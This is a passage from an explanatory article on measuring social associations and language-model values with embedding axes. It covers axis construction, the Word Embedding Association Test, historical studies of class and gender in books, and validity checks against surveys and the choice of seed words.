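# Measuring a language model's values with embedding axes, and the known pitfalls of the method

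## What is an embedding axis, and what could it measure?

An embedding axis is a direction in a vector space. Researchers build it from contrasting words or texts, such as "rich" and "poor", and use it as a scale to score other words or texts. The vectors come from models trained on large amounts of text. Sociologists have used such axes to study how books and news articles associate everyday things with class, gender and morality. AI researchers now use much the same arithmetic to find directions inside language models. They name some of these directions after human values, such as benevolence or achievement. When they add a direction to a model's internal state to change its output, they call it a steering vector.

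A scale of this kind is attractive for auditing an AI system because it would not depend on the system's own description of its values. Whether it works depends on what its scores measure, which a researcher's label for the axis does not establish.

### Word embeddings and cosine similarity

A word embedding assigns each word in a vocabulary one fixed list of numbers, usually a few hundred. This list, called a vector, places the word at a point in a space with that many dimensions. A training program sets the numbers using only information about which words occur near which others in a collection of text, and nobody decides what any single number stands for.

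The best-known program is word2vec. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) describes its skip-gram version, which trains vectors to predict nearby words. Each word has one main vector and a second vector for its appearances as a neighbour. For each word in the text, the program takes a real neighbour and a few words drawn at random from the vocabulary. It scores each pairing with a dot product (the two vectors are multiplied entry by entry and the results added up), then shifts the vectors slightly so that the real neighbour scores higher and the random words score lower. *Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings* (Arseniev-Koehler, 2021) explains another version, in which the program predicts a missing word from the words around it and each wrong prediction leads to a small correction.

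Similar words end up close together as a by-product of training. *The Geometry of Culture* (Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans, 2019) gives the example of "doctor" and "lawyer", which might both appear near "work" and "office". Training pulls both vectors towards the same neighbours, so they end up near each other even if the two words never appear together. The underlying assumption, which linguists call the distributional hypothesis, is that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings.

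*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) treats a trained embedding as a compressed table of word co-occurrences. The entry for words i and j is approximately log [P(i,j) / (P(i) P(j))], where P(i,j) is the probability that the two words appear within the same short stretch of text and P(i) and P(j) are their separate frequencies. A positive entry means the pair appears together more often than it would by chance. The table contains no other information, so whatever a researcher reads off the embedding must come from patterns of word use.

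Researchers usually compare two words by taking the cosine of the angle between their vectors, cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which is the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If both vectors have length one, the cosine is the dot product. In 300 dimensions, two random directions have a cosine between about −0.12 and 0.12 roughly 95% of the time, so a cosine as small as 0.3 can be a strong signal. This is only a rough guide, because real word vectors do not point in random directions.

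### Building an axis

The idea of an axis came from a surprising property of word vectors. Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for Madrid, minus the vector for Spain, plus the vector for France, is closer to the vector for Paris than to that of any other word. The difference between a country's vector and its capital's vector is roughly the same from one country to another.

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation in which a word is a bundle of two-way attributes (royal or not, feminine or masculine), and each attribute independently shifts the word's chances of appearing near other words. Subtracting "man" from "woman" cancels everything the two words share and leaves the contribution of gender, as does subtracting "king" from "queen". The pattern survives even when researchers delete the gendered word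 pairs from the corpus, which suggests that the whole vocabulary carries the information. The independence of the attributes is an idealisation. In real text, wealth often goes together with education and taste, so a difference between "rich" and "poor" can pick up some of each.

An axis is a more robust version of one such difference. The researcher picks several pairs of seed words, subtracts one word's vector from the other's in each pair, averages the differences, and projects the vectors of other words onto that average. In a two-dimensional example with invented numbers and word vectors of length one, let rich be (0.8, 0.6), poor (0, 1), affluent (1, 0) and destitute (0.6, 0.8).

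1. Subtract within each pair. Rich minus poor is (0.8, −0.4), and affluent minus destitute is (0.4, −0.8).
2. Average the differences, which gives (0.6, −0.6).
3. Scale the average to length one. Its length is √(0.36 + 0.36), or about 0.85, so the axis is about (0.71, −0.71).
4. Project each word by taking its dot product with the axis. Opera, at (0.96, 0.28), reads 0.71 × 0.96 − 0.71 × 0.28, or about +0.48. Boxing, at (0.28, 0.96), reads about −0.48.

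Opera therefore lies towards the affluent pole and boxing towards the poor one, even though the two words are fairly similar overall, with a cosine of 0.54. The choice of seed words matters a good deal, which we can see by keeping the same invented vectors and defining the axis with only one pair.

| Word | Rich − poor only | Affluent − destitute only | Both pairs averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opera | +0.73 | +0.18 | +0.48 |
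| Boxing | −0.18 | −0.73 | −0.48 |

The differences between real seed words vary in direction even more than the two in the invented example, which are 37 degrees apart. In *Semantic projection*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018) built axes for everyday properties such as size and danger, with three words at each end. For size, these were large, big and huge against small, little and tiny. Each axis therefore has nine possible differences. The angle between one difference and the mean of the other eight was about 57 degrees on average.

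The subtraction is necessary because closeness to "rich" alone can hide the contrast between two words. In the invented example, opera has a cosine of 0.94 with "rich" and boxing has 0.80, so both look wealthy. The contrast appears only after subtracting their closeness to "poor". Grand and colleagues tested this on real vectors by comparing readings with human ratings across 52 combinations of category and property, such as animals by size. The median correlation was 0.47 with both poles, 0.18 with only the "more" pole, and zero with only the "less" pole.

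A reading is thus the average amount by which a word is closer to one pole than to the other, divided by a constant. A reading of zero may mean that the word has nothing to do with wealth, or that it has strong ties to both wealth and poverty.

### From fixed vectors to activations

A language model also begins with one fixed vector for each token, a word or piece of a word. Each layer of the model then revises these vectors based on the surrounding text. The vector at a given layer is called an activation. In an example from *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), "bank" starts with the same vector in a sentence about a river and in one about depositing money, but ends with very different vectors. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) gives an example closer to measuring values, the reply "Not too bad actually", where the usual associations of "bad" are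 misleading. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found that in the early models ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, a single fixed vector could explain less than 5% of the variation in a word's activations, on average. It also found that activations lie in a narrow cone. In the last layer of GPT-2, the activations of two randomly chosen words have a cosine similarity close to 1, so a high similarity there means little unless compared with that baseline.

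The arithmetic of axes also works on a language model's activations. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, collected activations for 360 words from Llama and Qwen models and projected them onto 32 axes, each the average of ten antonym differences. In the Llama models, the projections correlated with human ratings on every axis, with correlations ranging from just above 0.3 to above 0.8. Unlike fixed word vectors, activations depend on the prompt, token and layer, so the researchers had to choose which to use. They put each word into four prompts (one was "Tell me about" followed by the word), averaged over the tokens of each prompt, and took the activations from a layer about 30% of the way through the small Llama model and halfway through the large one. Their results held up when they used only the last token. The choice of layer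 is harder to justify in general. Plisiecki (2026), in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap*, points out that different layers mix meaning with syntax, punctuation and word frequency in different proportions, and argues that this makes fixed word vectors the more transparent measuring instrument.

### Reliability and validity

Social scientists have long measured things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or socioeconomic status. They separate the construct, which is the thing they want to measure, from its operationalization, which is the procedure that produces a number. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought this vocabulary to computer science, and it fits embedding axes well. For example, if the construct is affluence, the operationalization might consist of four seed words, an average and a dot product.

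Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when incidental choices change. Jacobs and Wallach cite the case of a respected New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a statistical model of teaching quality. Teaching does not change that fast, so the score was unreliable. For a word axis, the incidental choices include the seed words and the sample of text, and for an axis in a language model they also include the prompt and the layer. The word "opera" moved from +0.73 to +0.18 when the seed pair changed, which is the same kind of failure.

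Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is supposed to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, distinguishes random error, which harms reliability, from systematic error, which harms validity. Averaging an axis over more seed pairs reduces only random error. If every word at the rich end is also more formal than its opposite, the axis partly measures formality, and adding more pairs with the same flaw will make the readings more consistent without making them more accurate.

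Two kinds of evidence for validity come up repeatedly with axes. One is agreement with an outside criterion, such as human ratings or a later outcome, that was not used to build the measure. The same method can pass and fail this test within a single embedding. Grand and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 with human ratings for first names by gender, but −0.15 for cities by cost. The criterion itself must also be sound. Jacobs and Wallach warn that two crime-prediction scores will agree if both treat arrests as a stand-in for crimes, and two embeddings of the same web text may likewise agree only because they share a source.

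The other is separation from related concepts, or discriminant validity. A measure should correlate with neighbouring constructs only as far as the constructs themselves are related. Jacobs and Wallach describe software that American health systems used to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, which it measured by the cost of their care. Black patients had less access to care, so their past costs were lower than those of white patients with comparable needs, and only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black. The score measured access as well as need, and an axis for morality could likewise measure politeness or positive sentiment as well as morality. Jacobs and Wallach add that validity is always a matter of degree, so no single correlation can establish it.

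### Three targets for a value reading

Researchers must say what an axis is supposed to measure before anyone can check its validity. An axis named after a value could be meant to measure associations in the training text, a model's representation of a concept, or a model's disposition to act on a value. For example, a researcher might contrast descriptions of kind and cruel acts, label the resulting direction "benevolence", and find that sentences about volunteers score high on it.

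If the finding is a claim about the training text, it means that people write about volunteers in much the way they write about kindness. Word embeddings are best suited to measuring such patterns, because they contain only information about which words occur together. Arseniev-Koehler distinguishes two views of how much these patterns mean: a weak view, that they only correlate with a word's meaning, and a strong view, that they are its meaning. On either view, the claim is about the people who wrote the text, and the model is only the instrument used to study them.

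As a claim about representation, the finding means that the network encodes volunteering and kindness in similar ways at a certain layer, and perhaps uses that similarity when it produces text. A model can represent a concept without having the corresponding attitude. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a model can represent fear while attributing it to a fictional character or to the user. It also concedes that a model trained on human writing may inherit the relations among fear, anger, joy and shame without having any emotional life. Karkada and colleagues supply a mechanism for such inheritance. The twelve months form a circle in both simple word embeddings and large language models, and their paper derives this circle from how often the months co-occur in text. One should therefore expect training data to give a model a roughly human-looking arrangement of value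 concepts, however the model behaves.

A model is disposed to act on benevolence if its choices tend to favour other people's welfare across a wide range of situations, including some in which it has a reason to choose otherwise. This definition adapts the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's account of desire, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies to AI agents. On that account, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The claim that a model has such a disposition is the one that matters most to an auditor. It is a claim about behaviour, so it needs no assumption about feelings.

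Experiments show that a model can recognise which action fits a value and still not choose it. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) asked models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek families to pick the option that best fitted a named value, and they were right 88.7% of the time on average. It then told the same models to answer as a person who strongly endorses the value, and accuracy dropped by up to 10%, even on scenarios where the model had already identified the right option. The drop is modest, and playing a role is not the same as acting on a value of one's own, so the experiment doesn't establish the models' own dispositions. A well-built benevolence axis might reflect only the information a model needs to recognise a benevolent act. To count as evidence of a disposition, its readings would have to predict what the model does in situations that weren't used to build the axis.

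## How did sociologists build axes of class, gender and morality, and do they match what people say?

Social scientists have the longest record of checking embedding axes against an outside criterion, usually a survey. If "opera" lies towards the affluent end of an axis, people should also tend to say opera is upper class. They often do, but the agreement is much closer for some axes than others, and only moderate for class.

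### From rating scales to word vectors

Scoring words between two opposites is older than word embeddings. In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues developed the semantic differential, an interview method in which people place a word on a scale between two opposed adjectives. For example, people judged whether "dictator" was closer to "smooth" or to "rough". As Kozlowski and colleagues recount, Osgood found that much of the variation in the answers came down to three underlying scales, which were evaluation (good or bad), potency (powerful or weak) and activity (lively or torpid). When he chose scales that were unrelated in meaning, these three accounted for much less of the variation. He concluded that the method captured the emotional side of a word's meaning but missed much of the rest.

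The semantic differential needs living respondents, so it can't show what people thought in 1910. Researchers can count keywords in old texts instead, but Stoltz and Taylor (2020), in *Cultural Cartography with Word Embeddings*, argue that counts suit either-or questions better than questions of degree. A keyword either counts as a reference to populism or doesn't, but sociologists usually want to know how populist a text is. Counts can also mislead. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, point out that "male nurse" is several times more common in text than "female nurse", since writers often don't state the expected gender. A simple count would therefore wrongly suggest that nursing is a male occupation. In the embedding, "nurse" is still closer to "female", because its position depends on all the words around it.

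Bolukbasi and colleagues built a gender axis by subtracting "he" from "she" in an embedding of Google News articles. Homemaker, nurse, receptionist and librarian were the occupations furthest towards "she", and maestro, skipper, protege and philosopher were furthest towards "he". Ten American crowd workers judged each analogy the axis produced, such as sewing for "she" and carpentry for "he", and confirmed that many reflected common stereotypes. The researchers also built an axis from "softball" to "football", which partly measured gender. "Receptionist" was one of the occupations furthest towards "softball", and they attributed 67% of that association to gender.

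They wanted to remove such stereotypes from embeddings before search engines and other software used them. Kozlowski and colleagues wanted to keep the stereotypes, because sociologists can use them as data on what a society associates with women or with poverty.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan turned this kind of comparison into a statistical test, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words as fast as they can. People are quicker when told to label flowers as pleasant and insects as unpleasant than when told to do the reverse, and psychologists treat the difference in reaction time as a measure of association. The WEAT uses cosines instead of reaction times.

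It needs four lists of words. X and Y are equally long lists of target words, such as flowers and insects. A and B are lists of attribute words, such as pleasant and unpleasant ones.

1. Score each target word w by its average cosine with the words in A minus its average cosine with the words in B: s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b).
2. Add up the scores of the words in X and subtract the sum of the scores in Y. This is the test statistic.
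3. Pool the target words and divide them into two equal groups in every possible way. The p-value is the share of these divisions that give a larger statistic than the real one.

The effect size is the mean score in X minus the mean score in Y, divided by the standard deviation of all the target words' scores.

The score in step 1 is the axis reading multiplied by the length of the averaged difference before scaling. Suppose A contains "rich" and "affluent" and B contains "poor" and "destitute". With the invented vectors used earlier, that length is 0.85 and "opera" has an axis reading of +0.48, so it scores +0.41.

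Caliskan and colleagues ran ten tests on an embedding trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, and all ten matched the direction of the human results. The effect size for flowers and insects was 1.50, compared with 1.35 in the original experiment with 32 people. For European American and African American names with pleasant and unpleasant words, it was 1.41, compared with 1.17. They also found an effect size of 1.50 for names from a field experiment in which economists sent out nearly 5,000 identical résumés under different names. In that experiment, applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to be offered an interview.

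The "subjects" of a WEAT are words, as Caliskan and colleagues stress, so its effect sizes and p-values do not mean the same as those of a study with human participants. They do not show that the embedding is more prejudiced than people are. The WEAT effect size also cannot exceed 2, because the standard deviation is taken over both groups of words and grows as the groups move apart. The value of 1.81 for male and female names with career and family words is close to that maximum, and it shows that the two lists of names hardly overlap in their associations with career and family.

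A WEAT result is also relative in two ways. The test found that young people's names were more pleasant than old people's names, with an effect size of 1.21. This could happen if young names were close to pleasant words and old names close to unpleasant ones, or if both were closer to pleasant words and the young names more so. Researchers have to look at the separate scores to find out which.

Caliskan and colleagues used a variant of the test to compare single words with facts about the world. Across 50 occupations, the strength of an occupation's association with female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of its American workers who were women. So some of what looks like stereotype in an embedding accurately reflects who does which job.

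### A century of class in books

Kozlowski and colleagues studied how the meaning of social class changed in the United States during the twentieth century. Sociologists have long held that class involves more than money, so the study used five axes for class and one each for morality and gender, which theorists often connect with class.

| Axis | Examples of antonym pairs |
|---|---|
| Affluence | rich–poor, luxurious–threadbare |
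| Employment | owner–worker, manager–staff |
| Status | prestigious–unprestigious, eminent–mundane |
| Education | educated–uneducated, literate–illiterate |
| Cultivation | refined–unrefined, urbane–boorish |
| Morality | good–evil, honest–dishonest |
| Gender | masculine–feminine, he–she |

The researchers took the word pairs from five thesauri. Two of these, from 1903 and 1912, helped them find words that have since fallen out of use, such as "penurious". The affluence axis has 42 pairs. When a word was missing from a decade's text, the researchers left out its pair for that decade. This keeps the axis consistent with the language of the time, but it also means that different decades are measured with slightly different axes.

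The text came from Google Ngrams, which lists how often short sequences of words appeared each year in about 6% of all books ever published. The researchers used the five-word sequences and trained a separate 300-dimensional embedding for each decade from the 1900s to the 1990s. To test how much a result depended on particular passages, they split each decade's text into 20 non-overlapping parts, trained an embedding on each part and repeated the measurement. They calculated a 90% confidence interval from the spread of the 20 results, adjusting for the larger size of the full corpus. Words that are rare or appear in very different contexts get wide intervals. The intervals don't account for the choice of seed words, which stayed the same in all 20 parts.

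Most of the findings concern the angles between axes. Kozlowski and colleagues treat two axes at right angles as unrelated in meaning. If the angle between affluence and morality is smaller than 90 degrees, the contrast between rich and poor runs partly in the same direction as the contrast between good and evil, and words that lie towards "rich" also tend to lie towards "good". An angle larger than 90 degrees means the reverse. The researchers got similar results when they correlated the positions of all words on the two axes. An angle describes how writers use words, and is not evidence that rich people are good or even that most writers would say they are.

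Education's relation to affluence changed the most. In the 1900s it was positive but weak, and cultivation and status were the axes closest to affluence. By the end of the century, education was the closest. The researchers also took the 50,000 most common words in each decade and used regression to predict a word's affluence reading from its education and cultivation readings. In the first half of the century, the coefficient for education was slightly negative, meaning that among equally cultivated words, the more educated ones tended to be slightly less affluent. Education was therefore associated with affluence only through its association with cultivation. By the 1990s, education had a strong positive relation to affluence even after controlling for cultivation.

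Census data support this finding. From 1950 to 2000, the correlation between an occupation's average income and its average years of schooling rose sharply, and the correlation between occupation names' scores on the affluence and education axes also rose. This shared rise is fairly weak evidence by itself, since many things rose over those decades. But the census figures are independent of the embeddings, and they concern the relation that changed most in the text.

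More surprisingly, affluence in novels and government reports leaned towards the feminine end of the gender axis, although men earned and owned more. The ten most affluent nouns of the 1900s included "fragrance", "perfume", "jewels" and "gems", all strongly feminine. Kozlowski and colleagues explain this with the sociologist Thorstein Veblen's 1899 observation that wealthy men displayed their money through the clothes and leisure of their wives and daughters. They also trained embeddings on the century's sociology articles, where affluence came to lean towards the masculine end in the second half of the century as the discipline turned its attention to inequality. An affluence axis therefore measures what a certain group of writers associates with wealth, which can differ from who actually has it.

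In books of the period, the morality axis was consistently close to the cultivation and education axes, and moderately related to status and affluence. It was negatively related to employment, with words for owners and bosses towards the immoral end and words for workers towards the moral end.

Many of these angles are close to 90 degrees. The study gives 79.3 degrees for employment and status and 85.5 degrees for cultivation and status, which correspond to cosines of about 0.19 and 0.08. The second cosine is small enough to arise by chance. The overall pattern is better evidence than any single angle, because the order of most angles stayed the same across ten separately trained embeddings.

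However, the seed words also stayed largely the same, so any bias they introduced into the axes would persist too. Eight of the nine education pairs set a word against its own negation, such as "schooled" and "unschooled", as do many of the cultivation pairs and some of the morality pairs. The employment pairs contain no negations and are all nouns for people. This difference may explain some of the closeness among education, cultivation and morality, and some of their distance from employment. The morality list also includes "noble" and "dignified", which had a class meaning before they had a moral one. This objection applies less to the changes over time than to the angles themselves, because a constant bias in the seed words cannot explain why education moved and the other axes mostly did not.

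Individual words moved much more than the axes did. Readings in one decade usually correlated above 0.9 with readings in the next, but the correlation between the 1900s and the 1990s was only 0.6 to 0.7. On the employment axis, "lords", "earl" and "bishop" were replaced by "speculator" and "mogul" at the employer's end, and "wage" and "earners" by "retirement" and "student" at the worker's end. By the end of the century, "patient" and "expectancy" also lay near the worker's end, for no clear reason. Kozlowski and colleagues decline to offer an explanation, noting that one can always be invented for such a result.

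The sociologists also tried to use the embedding to find which contrast mattered most. They took every pair of antonyms in a digital dictionary and calculated how much of the variation among all words each pair explained. The pair that explained the most was "steroidal" and "nonsteroidal". They have since advised choosing axes based on theory.

### Stereotypes and body weight

*Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2018) used embeddings from each decade between 1910 and 1990 to study attitudes towards women and ethnic minorities. It averaged the vectors of words for women, did the same for men, and compared each occupation or adjective's distance from the two averages. For ethnic groups, it used common surnames. This method follows the same logic as an axis, though it does not build one in the strict sense.

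On average, occupation words lay closer to men than to women throughout the century, but the gap narrowed from the 1950s to the 1990s as women entered these occupations. Adjectives' scores changed more between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the women's movement, than between any other neighbouring decades. Words for competence, such as "intelligent" and "logical", moved slowly towards women after 1960. At that rate, they would have been equally close to men and women shortly after 2020. Words for physical appearance showed no significant trend. The adjectives closest to Asian surnames included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel" in 1910, and "passive", "complacent" and "sensitive" in 1990.

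Garg and colleagues warn against reading much into the rank of a single word. "Hysterical" was among the five adjectives closest to women in 1920 and had dropped out of the top hundred by 1990, which fits its history as a diagnosis for women. But in the Google News embedding, it is closer to women than "emotional" is, which does not fit this pattern. They therefore rely on shifts across many words.

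Arseniev-Koehler and Foster (2020), in *Machine learning as a model for cultural learning*, applied the method to body weight. They trained word2vec on *New York Times* articles and measured words about weight along axes of gender, morality, health and social class. Obesity was associated with women, immorality, poor health and low class. The class association is historically recent, because fatness used to be a sign of prosperity and thinness a sign of poverty and illness.

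Sociologists disagree about how people come to hold privately the meanings that circulate in public, such as those in newspapers. Arseniev-Koehler and Foster's larger claim is that word2vec can serve as a simplified model of this process, since it too starts without any associations and learns them from the words it encounters. The embedding shows that the associations are present in the newspaper's language and that a simple learner can extract them. Showing that human readers acquire them in this way requires evidence from human readers. They cite an experiment that provides some evidence, in which certain ways of presenting obesity in a news article increased readers' prejudice against fat people.

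### How well the readings match surveys

Kozlowski and colleagues asked 398 Americans on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk to rate 59 items from 0 to 100 on three scales: working class to upper class, feminine to masculine, and white to African American. The items were occupations, foods, clothes, vehicles, kinds of music, sports and first names. They then correlated the average ratings with the items' positions on the matching axes in three embeddings.

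| Embedding | Class | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Ngrams (books, 2000–2012) | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Google News | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.44 |

The embedding of books did worst on all three scales, and books are the source for the study's historical findings. It did so badly on race that the researchers left race out of the historical analysis. One problem was that "black" and "white" are also colours. Another was that they had converted the text to lower case, which left only five of the seven word pairs for race usable.

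For an earlier period, the sociologists used a 1958 survey in which 30 college students rated 360 words on 20 semantic differential scales. They built 20 matching axes in a 1950s embedding and compared the positions of 349 of the words on those axes with the students' ratings. The correlation was positive and statistically significant on every scale. It was above 0.60 on six, including good–bad, kind–cruel, beautiful–ugly and true–false, and lower on scales such as rounded–angular, where the students had put most words near the middle.

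Garg and colleagues also compared their scores with old surveys and the census. They report the share of variance explained, so the correlations given here are its square roots. For gender and occupation in the Google News embedding, the correlation is about 0.71. For adjectives that people rated as masculine or feminine in 1977 and 1990, it is at least 0.31. For the ethnic make-up of occupations, it is about 0.53 for Hispanic workers and 0.25 for Asian workers.

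In *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs About People?*, Joseph and Morgan (2020) investigated why the results vary so much. They surveyed beliefs about 57 kinds of people, such as judges, thugs, toddlers and secretaries, on 17 dimensions, including age, gender, five racial and ethnic categories, Osgood's three scales and associations with institutions such as medicine and the law. They added three existing surveys and tested the method with 12 embeddings, several sets of seed words and several formulas for scoring a word. Across all combinations, the average correlation between the embedding scores and the survey results was 0.32.

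How well the embeddings matched the survey answers depended more on the dimension than on the method. They did far better on gender than on race, and also did well on associations with medicine and the family. Joseph and Morgan traced most of the difference to how far apart the survey answers placed the 57 kinds of people on each dimension. The farther apart they were, the better the embeddings did (correlation 0.91). People see a "mother" and a "guy" as very far apart in gender, but see most of the 57 as only slightly different in how likely they are to be Asian.

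The correlation between an axis's readings and people's ratings depends partly on how widely the chosen items vary. Suppose that a reading equals the true association plus a random error, and that the two vary equally. The correlation between reading and truth is then 1/√2, or 0.71. If the researcher picks items whose true associations are only half as spread out, and the error stays the same, the correlation falls to 0.45. A wider spread raises it. Kozlowski and colleagues chose their 59 items so that the ratings would differ widely, so their correlations are likely to be higher than a random list of nouns would give.

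Joseph and Morgan also examined single beliefs, such as how old people think a "boy" is compared with other kinds of people. With the best available version of the method for each dimension, the embedding ordered 74.9% of comparisons correctly. It was nearly always right at the extremes of a dimension but erratic in the middle. For example, it correctly placed "thug" and "criminal" among the kinds of people that respondents most associated with being Black, but it misplaced "liberal", and the researchers could not explain why. They suggest it may be safest to study only the most extreme results.

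Joseph and Morgan's data also show that a check can pass because of which items happen to be on the list. Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed gender bias from a version of the Google News embedding. In that version, readings on the gender axis correlated at only 0.05 with beliefs about the gender of the occupations Bolukbasi's team had used, but at 0.4 for Joseph and Morgan's own list of people.

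*Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2022) is the widest test of everyday knowledge, and the journal version of the study of size and danger axes described earlier. It made 52 comparisons with human judgments, each using ratings from 25 people. In 32 of them, both the correlation and the ordering of pairs were significantly better than chance. The typical embedding ordered 65% of item pairs the same way as the human raters, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

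Grand and colleagues also measured agreement among the raters by splitting them into two halves and correlating the halves' average ratings. The median was 0.94, so the axes could have done much better than their median of 0.47. When the ten most extreme items were removed from each of the 32 successful tests, the axes' median correlation with the ratings fell from 0.61 to 0.47, while agreement among the raters fell only from 0.95 to 0.90. The axes therefore hold some information about ordinary items, but less than about obvious ones like whales and mice.

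### What a correlation of 0.55 permits

The class axis has a correlation of about 0.55 with people's survey ratings, so it accounts for about 30% of the variation in those ratings (0.55 squared is 0.30). Predicting ratings from the axis gives a typical error only about 16% smaller than guessing the average rating for every item.

The figure is also uncertain because it is based on only 59 items, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 0.34 to 0.71. The differences between 0.53, 0.57 and 0.58 are therefore too small to show which embedding is best for class. The correlation of 0.27 for race in the embedding of books is barely distinguishable from zero.

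Ordering pairs is easier than predicting ratings. If ratings and readings both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.55 means that about 69% of pairs are in the right order. Kozlowski and colleagues counted only pairs that clearly differed in the survey, and the Google News embedding ordered 75.3% of them correctly for class. Accuracy varied widely by kind of item, and was 96.3% for sports but only 60.9% for occupations. Occupation is one of the main things sociologists mean by class, so the class axis did worst on the items that matter most to people who study class. For race, the embedding ordered 51.5% of occupation pairs correctly, about what guessing would achieve.

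Kozlowski and colleagues argue that their correlations are conservative because survey errors can only weaken the match. Random errors do weaken it, but the effect must be small here. Grand and colleagues got a reliability of 0.94 from 25 raters, and an average over several hundred people should be at least as stable. Correcting for a reliability of 0.94 would raise a correlation of 0.55 only to about 0.57. Most of the gap between 0.55 and a perfect correlation must have other causes, such as errors in the embedding, differences between what people write and what they tell a survey, or differences between the two questions. The survey asked about "upper class" and "working class", whereas the axis contrasts rich with poor.

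Such a correlation is reasonable evidence that the text contains information about how the public sees class, and it justifies comparing large groups of words. If the errors for individual words are independent, they tend to cancel out in an average, so a trend across 50,000 words is more trustworthy than the position of any one word. Averaging does not remove errors that the words share, including any from the choice of seed words or from how often a word appears. The correlation does not support a claim that one occupation ranks above another unless the two are far apart on the axis.

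A good result for one axis does not show that the others are valid. Of the seven axes in their study of class, Kozlowski and colleagues compared only affluence and gender with their own survey. The employment, status, education and cultivation axes had no such survey. The nearest check for morality is the 1958 survey, in which good–bad and kind–cruel were among the scales that best matched the embedding. Both are close to Osgood's evaluation scale, so a high correlation on them may mean only that the embedding separates words people like from words they dislike.

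## Do the readings survive a change of words or training text?

In the invented example, the reading of "opera" fell from +0.73 to +0.18 when "affluent" and "destitute" replaced "rich" and "poor" as seeds. The gap between "opera" and "boxing" stayed at 0.91, because the change lowered both readings by the same amount. A researcher who only wants to know which activity is more upper class would get the same answer from either pair of seeds.

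In real embeddings, changing the seed words that define an axis can alter comparisons between readings as well as single readings. Readings can also change when a researcher retrains the embedding on slightly different text, or on the same text with different random starting values.

### Different seed lists for one concept

In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 seed sets from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias in text. Seven papers reused seeds from earlier bias research, and six borrowed them from psychology or another social science. Others took them from census records, dictionaries, crowd workers or the text under study. Many papers gave no reason for their choice, and in one case Antoniak and Mimno could not find the full list.

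The choice of words in some lists partly builds in the result. One list for domestic work included "mom" and "mum", so it would lie close to words for women in almost any training text. A list for ugliness included "fat" and "wrinkled". A list for unpleasantness included "jail", "poverty" and "cancer", which writers may mention near a group's names for reasons other than dislike.

To test how much the choice of seed words matters, Antoniak and Mimno used fairly small collections of text, of the kind a sociologist or literary scholar might study: eleven weeks of *New York Times* articles, a set of Wikipedia articles, Goodreads reviews of romance novels, and Goodreads reviews of history and biography books. They drew 20 random samples of documents from each collection and trained a separate word2vec embedding on each sample, to distinguish the effect of the seed words from the effect of particular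 documents.

They then imagined a scholar who wants to know whether reviewers portray women more negatively in one genre than in the other. They took six lists of female words from five published papers, averaged the vectors in each list, and computed the cosine between that average and the average vector for a list of unpleasant words. The six lists gave similar results in the romance reviews but widely varying results in the history and biography reviews. The two genres differed greatly with some lists but not significantly with others, so the scholar's conclusion would depend on which paper the list came from. Results varied similarly in the large Google News embedding, so small collections of text are not the only cause.

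However, the six lists do not all represent the same concept. One contains "she", "her" and "woman", while another contains "nanny", "librarians", "socialite" and other words for stereotypically female roles. Reviewers could easily write about women in general and about nannies in different tones, so part of the variation is a real difference between concepts. Because the lists share the label "female", a researcher who copies one from an earlier paper may never notice this difference.

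### Poles that lie too close together

An axis should at least separate its own seed words. Antoniak and Mimno checked this with a measure they call coherence. They ranked the whole vocabulary along an axis and took the distance between the average ranks of the two seed sets, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the Wikipedia text, lists of career words and family words scored 0.93, but published lists of Black and White surnames scored only 0.05. Many Black and White Americans have the same surnames, and both lists included "harris" and "robinson", so the axis had almost no contrast to represent.

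They also looked at explained variance, which comes from a different way of building an axis. Bolukbasi and colleagues had applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences between paired seeds instead of averaging them. PCA finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, called the first component. Explained variance is the share of the total variation that lies along it. If this share is close to 100%, the differences are nearly parallel, and a single axis represents them well.

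For a larger test, Antoniak and Mimno generated artificial seed sets, each made of a random word and its four nearest neighbours. They paired sets matched for word frequency and part of speech, then measured the similarity of each pair as the cosine between the two sets' average vectors. For nouns in the Wikipedia text, this similarity had a correlation of −0.67 with explained variance, so a single direction tended to capture the contrast less well when the two sets were more alike.

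Most of this effect follows from arithmetic. If dᵢ is the difference for pair i and d̄ is the average of all n differences, then

Σ|dᵢ|² = n|d̄|² + Σ|dᵢ − d̄|².

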